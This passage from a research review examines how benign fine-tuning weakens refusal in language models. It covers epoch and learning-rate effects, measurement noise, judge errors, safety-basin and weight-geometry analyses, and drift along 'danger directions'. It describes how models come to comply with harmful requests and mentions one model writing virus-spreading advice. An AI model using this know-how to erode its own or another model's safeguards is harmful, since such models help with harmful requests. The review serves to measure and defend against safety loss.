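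Kim and colleagues varied the number of epochs and the learning rate together. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly for up to ten epochs at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵. At the higher rate, the ASR rose early and stayed high throughout training. At the lower rate, they report that the ASR fell from 15.56% to 8.56%, with a similar or better MT-Bench score. They do not state which epochs these figures come from, but the first is close to the 15.96% of their default run, which suggests that the ASR fell as training continued. They conclude that a lower rate lets the model settle in a more stable region of weight space, where it can be both safe and useful.

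Kim and colleagues also use this result to explain the flat curve of Qi and colleagues, which they attribute to a high learning rate such as 5 × 10⁻⁵. But in their epoch comparison, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 at 2 × 10⁻⁵, the lower of Kim and colleagues' two rates. The two sets of results are closer than Kim and colleagues suggest, because in both studies extra epochs on general instructions at 2 × 10⁻⁵ left the measured harm about the same or reduced it.

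Later epochs also have less effect when the learning rate decays. Kim and colleagues multiplied the rate by 0.85 at regular intervals. If the interval is one epoch, the learning rate summed over ten epochs is only 5.4 times its sum over the first epoch.

A constant learning rate avoids this problem. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained six small models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 families with LoRA at a constant rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Their data were 1,000 harmless examples modelled on Dolly, in English and translated into eight other languages. They trained a separate model for each language and used three random seeds for each run. They then tested the models on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench and measured the compliance rate, which is the share of requests that a model fulfils.

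One epoch of fine-tuning on the English data raised Gemma-3-1B's compliance rate on the English test from 30.2% to 65.5%, and Llama-3.2-1B's from 34.5% to 38.4%. Training for three epochs instead of one seldom changed the English results much. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that a small amount of fine-tuning can undo most of the safety training in some models. When they tested the models in the language of the fine-tuning data, three epochs sometimes gave lower compliance than one, particularly for Qwen3-0.6B.

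Hawkins and colleagues tried five epochs in only a few settings, and the compliance rate frequently dropped to zero. They interpret the zeros as a collapse in the models' abilities rather than as perfect safety. Their results therefore support a plateau from one to three epochs, but don't show that it extends to five.

### Loss followed by recovery

The most detailed evidence for a recovery comes from Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who measured safety after each of five epochs. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with LoRA, using a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a batch size that was usually 16. Their data included Alpaca, GSM8K, Science10k (science questions with written reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice science questions from school tests) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage). They trained four versions for each model and dataset, combining two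 LoRA ranks with two choices of which layers to adapt. The models then answered 1,840 harmful requests, and Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers.

Averaged over the four versions, the harmfulness rate generally rose in the first and second epochs and fell in later ones. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and Qwen3-4B was safer. Only Llama-3.2-1B ended up more harmful on average.

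Vishnubhotla and colleagues plot the epoch-by-epoch results as curves but don't list the values. They do list the harmfulness rate of the checkpoint with the best task accuracy, which usually came from the last epoch.

| Model | Before | GSM8K | Science10k | BoolQ | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.39% | 11.23% | 10.76% | 17.14% | 10.65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.11% | 6.93% | 3.62% | 7.78% | 6.51% |
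| Qwen3-4B | 27.01% | 8.46% | 14.15% | 5.18% | 48.74% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.80% | 7.03% | 5.71% | 7.10% | 35.76% |

The two very high figures for ARC are misleading because models trained to answer with a single letter also answered harmful requests that way, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. On the other datasets, the final figures for the two 8-billion-parameter models were within 3 points of their starting values.

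A model's harmfulness rate can fall even if the model hasn't started refusing again. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used the SORRY-Bench judge to measure compliance. For Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness fell between epochs 1 and 5 while compliance generally rose, so the model was refusing less often but giving answers that Llama Guard rated less harmful. In the Alpaca runs, the two measures agreed more closely in larger models, so the recovery in the 8-billion-weight models is more likely to include a real return of refusals.

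Llama-3.2-1B was only a partial exception. Like the other models, it became less harmful after an early peak, but it did not fully return to its starting level. The results of Qi and colleagues for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and perhaps those of Kim and colleagues at the lower learning rate, have the same shape. In both, measured harm fell with further training but stayed well above its level before fine-tuning. "Little change" and "recovery" may therefore describe the same kind of curve, with a smaller or larger decline after the peak. The steady rise over 20 epochs is harder to reconcile with the other results.

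### The same model and data, with different results

Two of the studies trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, the attack success rate rose by 13 percentage points. But in the runs by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, the harmfulness rate at the most accurate checkpoint was less than 2 points higher than before training.

One study trained for 20 epochs with a batch size of 64 and the other for five epochs with a batch size of 16, so both made about 2,335 updates. The difference in epochs therefore doesn't seem to explain their different results. The 20-epoch study measured ASR at 5, 10 and 20 epochs, which correspond to about 1.25, 2.5 and 5 epochs in the other study. If the number of updates controlled the recovery, the ASR should have peaked early and then fallen, but it rose throughout.

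Another possible explanation is the number of times the model sees each example. Vishnubhotla and colleagues stopped after five passes through the data, and the other study took its first measurement at that point. Both results could fit a single curve that rises during the first two passes, falls until about the fifth, and then rises slowly. Palit and colleagues describe a similar sequence for stored facts, with lasting erosion after the recovery.

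*Learning to Stay Safe* offers some support for this idea, since its 20-epoch runs on GSM8K also left Llama-3.1-8B with a much higher ASR. However, Kim and colleagues trained for up to ten epochs at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and reported a lower ASR rather than a second rise, although they used general instruction data and a decaying learning rate. All three GSM8K studies also used different harmful requests or judges, which could account for part of the gap. Testing the idea would require measuring safety after every epoch of a 20-epoch run with the same requests and judge.

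### Possible reasons for the conflict

Learning rate is the only proposed reason for the conflict that these studies tested together with the number of epochs. Kim and colleagues varied both on the same model and data, and found that the way harm changed over epochs depended on the learning rate. This is good evidence that learning rate affects how much harm remains after a long run, at least for Llama-2 on Dolly. But it cannot explain the whole conflict, because harm rose steadily on mathematics and code, stayed flat on Alpaca and declined on Dolly, all at a stated rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

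Hawkins and colleagues also compared LoRA scaling factors of 2 and 8 after one epoch. Changing this factor has an effect similar to changing the learning rate. With English training data, Gemma-3-1B complied with 44.1% of the harmful requests at the lower factor and 65.5% at the higher one, while Llama-3.2-1B complied with 35.0% and 38.4%. Quadrupling the scaling factor therefore made a large difference for Gemma, while tripling the number of epochs generally made little difference on the English test. This agrees with the learning-rate sweeps, in which larger steps weakened refusal more than additional steps did.

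The learning rate schedule may matter as much as the peak rate. Vishnubhotla and colleagues raised the learning rate over the first 5% of training and then lowered it linearly. If it reached zero at the end, the first two epochs accounted for about 62% of the summed learning rate and the fifth for about 4%. Harmfulness rose when the rate was high and fell when it was low. Large, noisy updates may have caused some of the early damage, which may then have disappeared as the updates shrank and the weights settled. Kim and colleagues also used a decaying rate and reported a decline. Hawkins and colleagues used a constant rate and found mostly unchanged English results at three epochs and apparent collapse at five.

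This is only conjecture, because the three studies differ in many other ways. A direct test would repeat the five-epoch LoRA runs at a constant learning rate. If harmfulness stayed near its peak, the recovery would be due to the schedule rather than the extra passes through the data. Developers could then get the same benefit from a shorter run that ends at a low learning rate.

LoRA does not seem to be the deciding factor. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a recovery with LoRA, but *Learning to Stay Safe* also used LoRA and found a large net loss after 20 epochs. The damage did not rise steadily under full fine-tuning in the Llama-2 runs on Alpaca. None of these studies compared LoRA and full fine-tuning over several epochs on the same model and data, so this evidence is indirect. Qi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues disagreed about which method is safer, but their single-run comparisons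 don't measure how the damage changes from epoch to epoch.

Model size also poorly explains the main disagreement, since Llama-3.1-8B appears on both sides. Size may still affect how much compliance changes. When Hawkins and colleagues trained on English data for one epoch, Gemma-3-1B's compliance more than doubled on the English test, while Gemma-3-4B's barely changed. Not every model family showed such a simple pattern. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested only one model with about a billion weights, so its incomplete recovery could reflect its size or something else about that model.

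Data format clearly affects the results when the answers are very short, as in ARC and BoolQ. With longer answers, format does not reliably predict whether the model recovers. Llama-3.1-8B's harmfulness fell over the epochs on general instructions, worked mathematics problems and science questions with reasoning, but the other study found a rise on the same mathematics problems. None of these studies isolated format by training on the same content in several formats for several epochs. Hawkins and colleagues kept the content roughly the same and changed the language, which made a large difference. After one epoch on the Hindi version of the data, Gemma-3-1B complied with 76.8% of the English requests, compared with 65.5% after the English version.

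A model that gives many unsafe answers at the start has more room to improve, which could help explain why Qwen3-4B became so much safer on GSM8K. Qwen3-0.6B also started with a high rate of unsafe answers in the tests by Hawkins and colleagues, and its rate fell from 83.2% to 69.8% after one epoch on English data. But a high starting rate does not guarantee a decline. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B rose from 23.6% to 42.0% and Gemma-3-1B rose from 30.2% to 65.5%. Something specific to the Qwen3 models, such as how they were trained to refuse, may matter more than the starting rate. Researchers could test this by comparing versions of one model that differ only in their safety training.

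The last possible explanation for the fall in the harmfulness rate after the first epoch is that long runs reduce general ability. Qi and colleagues suggest that overfitting makes a model worse at everything, including writing harmful answers. The rate counts only answers with the top score of 5, so worse answers could lower it even if the model refused no more often. Qi and colleagues did not test this explanation. They measured GPT-3.5 Turbo's general ability after one epoch on Alpaca, when its MT-Bench score had already dropped from 8.00 to 6.68, but not after three or five epochs.

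The average harmfulness scores suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo regained some caution between one and five epochs, rather than just writing more clumsily. Clumsier writing should have turned many 5s into 4s or 3s and lowered the average only slightly. The average fell by 0.44, from 2.47 to 2.03, while the share of answers scoring 5 fell by 8.8 percentage points. Even if all the answers that lost their 5 had dropped to the minimum score of 1, the average would have fallen by only 0.35, so some other answers must also have become less harmful. This check is only partial, because an answer too poor to be of any use might also receive a low score.

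The evidence for lost ability is stronger in the five-epoch runs of Hawkins and colleagues, where compliance fell to zero, but they inferred the collapse from those zeros. The evidence is weaker for the recovery that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found, because accuracy on the training task rose as harmfulness fell, and a general collapse would have lowered accuracy too. They also measured the perplexity of the answers to harmful requests, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability. For Qwen3-4B, answers with higher perplexity tended to have higher harmfulness rates under Llama Guard, so growing incoherence should have raised the measured harm. They say the mechanism behind the recovery is still unclear.

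## How the measuring instrument changes the curve

The epoch studies may disagree partly because they measured safety differently. Each curve depends on the set of harmful requests, the way answers are sampled and the judge, and often on only one trained model per setting. Changing any of these can move a point on the curve by several percentage points, which is as large as many of the differences between epochs.

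### Repeating the same run

Kathleen Fraser and three colleagues measured this variation in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B with LoRA for five epochs on Dolly and on an equally large subset of Alpaca. They ran each setup with five random seeds, which control random parts of training such as the order of the examples. Including the runs on self-written answers, this produced 150 checkpoints, and they measured each one's compliance rate on SORRY-Bench.

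Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. The gap between the highest and lowest of five results averages about 2.3 standard deviations, so a 9-point gap suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. That is probably too high for a typical setting, since this setting had the widest gap. Still, the gap is about as large as the 8.8-point fall that Qi and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 Turbo between one and five epochs.

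Fraser and colleagues also tested single checkpoints five times each at a temperature of 0.7. (Temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one.) Scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before, and the spread changed with the number of epochs. This is probably because fine-tuning moves some requests from near-certain refusal towards the middle. A request with refusal probability p adds p(1 − p) to the variance, which is about 0.01 at p = 0.99 but 0.25 at p = 0.5. If this explanation is right, measurements are noisiest where refusal is changing fastest.

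The average scores were more consistent. In all four combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuning made the model fulfil many more requests, and further epochs either raised the score or left it at the higher level. Llama's average was always higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a single run could have shown the opposite. Temperature made no visible difference to Mistral. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the pre-trained versions, so it is unclear how much safety training they had before fine-tuning.

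A model's answers to the same request can vary even without fine-tuning. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four released models on 876 harmful requests, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Each answer was labelled as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance, and between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. For Llama-3.1-8B, the label of a single answer matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, so a test set with many of them will give noisier results.

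### Sampling error

A refusal rate p measured on n requests has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a refusal rate of 90%, a test with 313 requests (the size of the StrongREJECT set) has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 313) = 0.017, which gives a 95% margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. The margin is 5.9 points with 100 requests and 1.4 points with the 1,840 that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used. Halving the margin takes four times as many requests.

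The difference between two checkpoints' scores is noisier than either score. If each checkpoint answered its own random sample of requests, the margin of error on the difference would be √2 times the margin on a single score, or 4.7 points with 313 requests and 8.3 with 100. A fall from 90% to 84% on 100 requests could then easily be due to chance.

Researchers normally give every checkpoint the same requests, which allows a more precise comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends taking the difference on each question and calculating the error from those differences. If b requests switch from refusal to compliance and c switch back, the standard error of the change is

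√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose a model refuses 282 of 313 requests at one checkpoint and 272 at the next, a fall of 3.2 percentage points. If 14 requests switched to compliance and 4 switched back, the margin of error is 2.6 points and the fall is probably real. If 30 switched and 20 switched back, the margin is 4.4 points and the same fall could be chance. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the two refusal rates alone, so a paper needs to report the number of switches in each direction or the paired error.

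A curve with ten checkpoints has nine neighbouring pairs. If each pair is tested at the usual 5% significance level, a flat curve would show an average of 0.45 false changes. A single significant change is therefore weak evidence of a threshold unless it appears again in another run.

Sampling several answers to each request helps, but only up to a point. With K answers per request, the variance of the average score is

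(1/n) × [variance of pᵢ between requests + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / K]

where pᵢ is the chance of an unsafe answer to request i. A larger K reduces only the second term. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing and averaging together can detect differences several times smaller in controlled experiments, because pairing removes much of the variation between requests.

The n × K answers are not independent. If a model gave the same answer to a request all ten times, counting ten results would make the standard error √10, or about 3.2, times too small. *evalci* (2026) warns that correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones for this reason. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines understate standard errors by 40% to 60%.

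Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove the noise. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the same four checkpoints twice at temperature 0 on 200 harmful requests. One retrained model scored 3.0 points less safe than the original in the first test and 5.5 points safer in the second. Almost none of the answers were identical between the tests. The researchers attribute this to tiny rounding differences on the processors, which can change one token and then everything after it. The judge was much more consistent, and when it graded the saved answers from the second test five times, all five verdicts agreed in 98.7% of cases.

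None of these margins includes the effect of the training seed. A paired test can show that the third checkpoint of a run refuses less than the second, but showing that a third epoch generally reduces refusal requires several runs.

### What a judge's errors do to a curve

If u is the true share of unsafe answers, the judge reports

measured rate = (1 − FNR) × u + FPR × (1 − u)

where FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of unsafe answers that the judge calls safe, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of safe answers that it calls unsafe. If both error rates stay constant, the measured curve keeps its shape but its slope shrinks by a factor of 1 − FNR − FPR.

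*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) measured these errors for four judges on 100 human-labelled answers. Based on its figures, a true rise of 10 points in unsafe answers would appear as 8.6 points with WildGuard, 6.6 with the HarmBench classifier and 4.0 with ShieldGemma. General chat models can be worse judges. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested three of them on 596 human-labelled answers, and they caught between 6% and 65% of the unsafe ones.

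The shape of the curve can change if the judge's errors depend on writing style, since fine-tuning often changes a model's style. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers as stories, and human annotators agreed that the rewritten answers were as safe or unsafe as before. The HarmBench classifier's false negative rate rose from 0.12 to 0.36, and its false positive rate fell from 0.22 to 0.14. If 20% of a model's answers were truly unsafe throughout, this change of style would lower the measured rate from 35% to 24%, which would look like a recovery. This is an extreme case, because few developers train models to write stories, and rewriting the answers as bullet points had little effect. The error rates of Llama Guard 3, the judge that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, also changed less, by at most 0.02 for false negatives and 0.06 for false positives.

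Judges also disagree about what counts as unsafe. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven judges and found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.232, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Judges that check for compliance, such as StrongREJECT, differed consistently from those that check for listed kinds of harm, such as Llama Guard, so averaging over more answers would not remove the disagreement.

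The choice of judge model affects how large a safety loss appears. Latif and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-3B with VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built on it. On SORRY-Bench, the increase in unsafe answers was 2.2 points (12.3% to 14.5%) when scored by a general-purpose judge model and 10.3 points (28.2% to 38.5%) when scored by the benchmark's own judge.

They report that judges nevertheless rank checkpoints in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. But three judges each pick a different checkpoint as the least safe of the three examples listed, all from the OLMo 3 family. Judges may agree on large differences between models and still disagree on neighbouring points of one curve.

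### Refusal, harm and the choice of requests

Refusal and harmlessness can move in opposite directions because an answer can comply with a harmful request without being harmful. Ignoring refusals that a judge wrongly marks as harmful,

harmfulness rate = compliance rate × share of complying answers that are harmful

A model can score as safer on harmfulness rate even though it refuses less often. If compliance rises from 40% to 50% while the harmful share of the answers in which the model complies falls from 50% to 30%, the harmfulness rate drops from 20% to 15%.

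Fraser and colleagues found that one of these two quantities can rise while the other changes little. They measured the toxicity of answers to hate-speech requests as the probability that a reader would find the text toxic. Llama trained on Dolly fulfilled more requests as training continued, but the average toxicity of its answers changed little. When asked for insults to use at a family dinner, it wrote a sentence about the economy. The judge counted this as compliance, although the sentence's toxicity score was only 0.04. The Mistral model's answers did become more toxic.

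The choice between these measures explains part of the conflict over epochs. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw Llama-3.2-1B recover on harmfulness but not on compliance. Fraser and colleagues measured compliance with the same judge and also saw no recovery. So the two studies largely agree that this small model refused less as training continued. The choice of measure explains less of the conflict for the larger models, where the two measures agreed more closely.

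The choice of requests also affects the measured curve. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used 1,840 requests: 700 from BeaverTails-Eval, 500 from a larger BeaverTails collection that GPT-4o had labelled as clearly harmful in intent, 440 from SORRY-Bench and 200 from XSTest. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was well below its starting harmfulness rate on SORRY-Bench but above it on the harmful-intent set, with the same weights and the same judge. The general decline over the epochs appeared on all four sets, so the shape of the curve was more reliable than the comparison with the starting model. A pooled score also depends on the mix of requests, and about two thirds of these came from BeaverTails.

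Incoherent answers are also hard to classify as refusal or compliance. The single-letter answers from models trained on multiple-choice questions probably looked nothing like the conversations Llama Guard was trained on. One Llama model trained on true-or-false questions answered "FALSE" to a request for help hiding evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard labeled this unsafe. Under the SORRY-Bench judge's instructions, an answer counts as compliance only if it directly helps with the request, so the judge should label the same reply safe. Neither label shows whether the model would refuse if it could still write a sentence.

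Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting the perplexity of the answers and suggest rewriting safety tests in the format of the training task. Perplexity will catch stray letters and garbled text, but it can miss a model that repeats itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

### Scoring the reasoning and the answer

A reasoning model's written chain of thought, or trace, may be harmful even when a polite refusal follows it, and some responses never reach an answer. Latif and colleagues define three scores, each equal to 1 if the judge finds substantive help with the harmful request and 0 otherwise:

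- Ans judges only the final answer, and its average leaves out responses without one.
- Any judges the trace and the answer separately and is 1 if either is unsafe.
- Full judges the whole response at once.

They also report answer coverage, the share of responses that contain a final answer. VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 765 of 1,200 harmful requests, and 140 of those answers were unsafe, so its Ans rate was 18.3%. Dividing by all 1,200 requests would lower the rate to 11.7%, but that treats the 435 missing answers as refusals. If all the missing answers had been unsafe, the rate across all requests would have been 47.9%.

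These answers were missing mostly because of how the model was sampled. At temperature 0, it tended to repeat itself without finishing, and 87% of the unfinished responses contained the same long passage at least three times. At temperature 0.6, the same model answered 97.1% of the time on a smaller set of requests. If reasoning fine-tuning makes a model more prone to such loops, an attack success rate (ASR) that counts missing answers as safe will fall as training continues, even if the model refuses no more often.

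Any has the opposite bias when the starting model writes no trace, because the reasoning model can then be marked unsafe for its trace as well as its answer. Turning on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, without changing its weights, raised Ans by 1.7 points and Any by 5.2. Any is still useful because users of open models can read the trace, but only Ans compares the same part of the output from both models.

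Full is a separate judgement rather than a combination of the other two, so it can contradict them. For VibeThinker-3B, 41 of 1,600 responses had an unsafe answer but a safe Full score. The judge also received only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of long texts, so it could miss harmful material in the middle of a trace.

### What a credible curve should report

At a minimum, a paper that plots refusal against dose should give:

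- the starting model's score under the same test, and the number of steps, batch size and learning-rate schedule behind each checkpoint
- refusal and harmfulness as separate rates, with results for each set of requests and the number of requests in it
- the temperature, the number of answers per request and the exact judge, with its error rates on human-labelled answers from both early and late checkpoints
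- paired differences between checkpoints with their margins of error, and a repeat test of one unchanged checkpoint to show the noise
- results from several training seeds (Fraser and colleagues used five), shown individually or as a range
- the share of incoherent answers and, for reasoning models, Ans, Any and answer coverage

Most of these require little more than extra testing. Additional seeds are expensive, but a researcher can save money by repeating only the part of the curve where refusal appears to drop or recover.

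## Gradual or abrupt: evidence from the weights

Refusal might decline in proportion to the amount of training, or it might hold until training reaches a threshold and then drop sharply. Most of the curves measured so far have at most one point per epoch, which is too few to tell which happens. Researchers have also studied this without training, by changing a model's weights directly and testing how far they can move before the model stops refusing.

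### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, took an aligned model with weights θ, drew a random direction d, and tested the models with weights

θ + α d̂

for values of α from −0.5 to 0.5. They rescaled the direction so that its length in each layer equals the length of that layer's own weights. An α of 0.1 therefore shifts every layer by a tenth of its size. They divided the range into 20 steps, each a shift of about 5%. At each point they gave the model the first 80 requests of AdvBench and counted the answers without a refusal phrase.

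The plot of attack success rate (ASR) against α had the same shape for Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. Near the original weights, the ASR stayed as low as the original model's, but further away it jumped, almost like a step function. Peng and colleagues call the flat region the safety basin. They also found it when they changed the weights in two random directions at once, used Llama Guard 2 as the judge, or tested another set of requests. The basin was wider for the 13-billion-weight Llama-2 than for the 7-billion-weight version.

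If fine-tuning moves the weights steadily outwards, a basin with a flat floor and steep walls implies that refusal should hold steady at first and then fall steeply. By contrast, Llama-2's scores on three subjects from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, changed gradually, and its abstract algebra score peaked at α = 0.2 instead of at the original weights. A developer who watched only task scores might therefore not notice when the model left the basin.

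The walls may be less steep than they look. Neighbouring points on the grid differ by 5% of each layer's size, and a fine-tuning run might take many steps to cover that distance, or never cover it. The far ends of the plot also mix two kinds of failure. In the answers Peng and colleagues print for Llama-2 along one direction, the model wrote fluent advice on spreading computer viruses at α = −0.25 but still refused at α = 0.25. At both ends of the plot it produced fragments of text, which are counted as unsafe when answers are matched against a phrase list.

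The basin also depends on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. Peng and colleagues score a basin by averaging 100 minus the ASR over the sampled points. Removing the default system prompt from an early version of Mistral-7B lowered its score from 74.11 to 20.78. Peng and colleagues propose using the score to predict fine-tuning risk, but there is little evidence that it works. Llama-2 scored 85.32 and Vicuna 73.26, yet their ASRs were similar after training on ten harmful examples, at 85.2% and 89.2%.

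*AsFT* (2025) defines the basin as the set of weight shifts, within fixed limits, for which the ASR stays below a chosen threshold. A basin defined this way has an edge even if the ASR rises gently, so evidence of an abrupt fall in refusal would be a steep rise in the ASR at that edge, not the existence of the basin.

Peng and colleagues believe the basin shape is unique to safety, but *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports basins for mathematics and coding too. It finds that performance is nearly constant inside a basin and collapses outside it, and that basins grow with model size. If these findings are right, it may be true only for certain models and tests that safety fails abruptly while ability declines gradually.

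### Noise, distance and merging

Kim and colleagues ran a simpler version of the experiment, adding independent Gaussian noise to the weights with a standard deviation σ between 0.001 and 0.006. At about σ = 0.004, the model's safety disappeared, while its MT-Bench score was still declining slowly. They conclude that safety occupies a narrower region of weight space than general usefulness, which agrees with Peng and colleagues' findings.

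They also compared fine-tuned models with the original and found that the ASR tended to be higher for models whose weights had moved further. This correlation doesn't show whether refusal is lost gradually or abruptly, because either could produce it. Distance also doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. When Kim and colleagues penalized large weight changes, the ASR after training on Dolly fell only from 15.96% to 14.42%, and after Alpaca it stayed at 18.46%. The penalty may have been too weak to matter.

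Merging is more informative. It mixes the original weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

θ = w θ₀ + (1 − w) θ₁

Raising w from 0 to 0.5 takes the model halfway back along a straight line. Kim and colleagues write that this "reduced ASR by less than 3%", but they present it as a success, so they probably mean ASR fell to less than 3%. MT-Bench scores stayed fairly steady.

Suppose the fine-tuned model was the paper's default Dolly run, which had an ASR of 15.96%. If harm were proportional to distance, the halfway model would have an ASR of about 8%. An ASR below 3% means that the first half of the distance caused less than a fifth of the damage. Refusal therefore seems to weaken slowly at first along the line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones, although this result doesn't require an abrupt drop later. Training may also have followed a curved path to the same endpoint,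 with refusal changing differently along the way.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* may explain why going halfway back helps so much. It finds that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss landscape on harmful content, and infers that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights without erasing it.

### The puzzle of weight averaging

The best results in Kim and colleagues' paper come from an exponential moving average of the weights. After each training step t, it updates the average θ̄ by

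θ̄ₜ = w θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − w) θₜ

where w is now the share that the previous average keeps. The ASR after training on Dolly was 2.70%, lower than the 4.62% from tuned settings, and after Alpaca it was 3.08%. The Llama-2 model also scored 80.00 on harmless prompts that look suspicious, almost the same as the default run, so averaging avoided much of the extra caution that came with the tuned settings.

It is hard to see why the averaging worked. The 2.70% appears in a table beside w = 0.25, but the description of the experiment gives 0.1. At w = 0.25, the average is 75% the current weights, 19% the previous step's and 5% the step before that. After ten steps, the original weights contribute less than a millionth. A plain average like this is nearly the same as the current model and could hardly lower the ASR by 13 points.

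The method might instead feed the average back into training, so that each step starts from it. The paper points both ways. It states that training optimises θₜ while the average is updated "concurrently", which suggests two separate sets of weights, but it also describes the method as merging safety back in during each step. With feedback, the weights after a step would be

θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − w) × update

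and w = 0.25 would do the same as cutting the learning rate by a quarter. Averaging only every fifth or tenth step would shrink the total movement by about the same quarter. Yet Kim and colleagues report ASRs of 12.12% and 12.69% for those versions, far above 2.70%.

A third possibility is that every step pulls the model a quarter of the way back to the original weights. The model could then never move more than about three steps' worth from the original, or 30 to 40 steps' worth with a pull every tenth step. That would explain why frequency mattered so much. But a model only three steps from the original should also converse about as well as the original, and the averaged model's MT-Bench score of 4.33 is well below the original's 6.27 on the public leaderboard. Even allowing for the different judges, none of the three readings fits all the numbers well. The result is a reason to try weight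 averaging, but we can't infer the shape of the refusal curve from it until the procedure is known.

### Why random noise is a poor stand-in for training

Training follows gradients that share structure from one step to the next. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the few directions in which training moves, so it fails to capture the path. To follow a real run, they drew a line from the initial weights to the final ones and placed the checkpoints along it. Llama-2 moved further from its starting point with each epoch until it left the basin. But they trained it on 100 harmful examples and saved one checkpoint per epoch, so the experiment doesn't show how benign training behaves or what happened between checkpoints.

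The distances involved are also very different. Noise with σ = 0.004 on each of 7 billion weights has a total length of about

0.004 × √(7 × 10⁹) ≈ 335

while the vertical axis of Kim and colleagues' distance plot ends at 6. They don't define their distance, but if it is the ordinary Euclidean length and both tests used Llama-2-7B-Chat, the noise that removed safety moved the weights more than 50 times as far as fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning therefore does far more damage per unit of distance than noise.

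*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could happen. Suppose refusal depends on only d directions in a space of n weights. On average, a random shift puts a fraction d/n of its squared length into those directions. With an illustrative d of 1,000 and n of 7 billion, that is one part in 7 million. A large random shift leaves refusal intact because almost none of the shift is in those directions. So the basin can be wide under random noise and still very narrow along a training path.

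Other tests also find that the effect on safety depends on the direction of the weight change. Chen and colleagues find that the landscape is consistently sharp in the worst directions, and that training on adversarial data moves almost straight along them. *AsFT* reports that safety survives shifts along the line between an unaligned model and its aligned version, but that perpendicular shifts are strongly associated with harmful updates and degrade safety quickly. Nearly every random direction is also perpendicular to that line, so the damage must come from particular perpendicular directions rather than from simply leaving the line.

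Springer and colleagues also derive how harm should grow during benign training. They assume that the first updates almost miss the sensitive directions. The curvature of the training loss then bends the path towards them, so that displacement in those directions grows at least as fast as γt², where t is training time and γ measures the bending. Loss of alignment grows with the square of that displacement, multiplied by the sharpness λ:

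λ × (γt²)² = λγ²t⁴

If harm follows this curve, the first half of a run causes one sixteenth of the total damage, and the last 16% causes half. The formula contains no threshold, but with few checkpoints the steep rise near the end would be easy to mistake for one.

The law applies only to early training and depends on idealised assumptions, including very small steps and a starting model that already gives exactly the intended answers. "Loss of alignment" here means a fall in the log-probability of those answers, not a count of lost refusals. The formula has no plateau, so it can't describe the runs in which nearly all the harm appeared in the first epoch, though it might describe the beginning of that epoch.

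### Drift during benign fine-tuning

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed real training paths on harmless data. They trained Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on 5,000 examples from Dolly or Alpaca for ten epochs. Each run took 6,250 steps at a batch size of 8. They saved a checkpoint every 150 steps.

To measure how benign fine-tuning moved the weights, they first fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on 3,000 unsafe examples. The difference between that copy's weights and the original's is a "danger direction". They computed two danger directions from different unsafe datasets, and a "safety direction" by preference training on safe answers. They then calculated how far the weights had moved along each direction at each checkpoint of a benign run.

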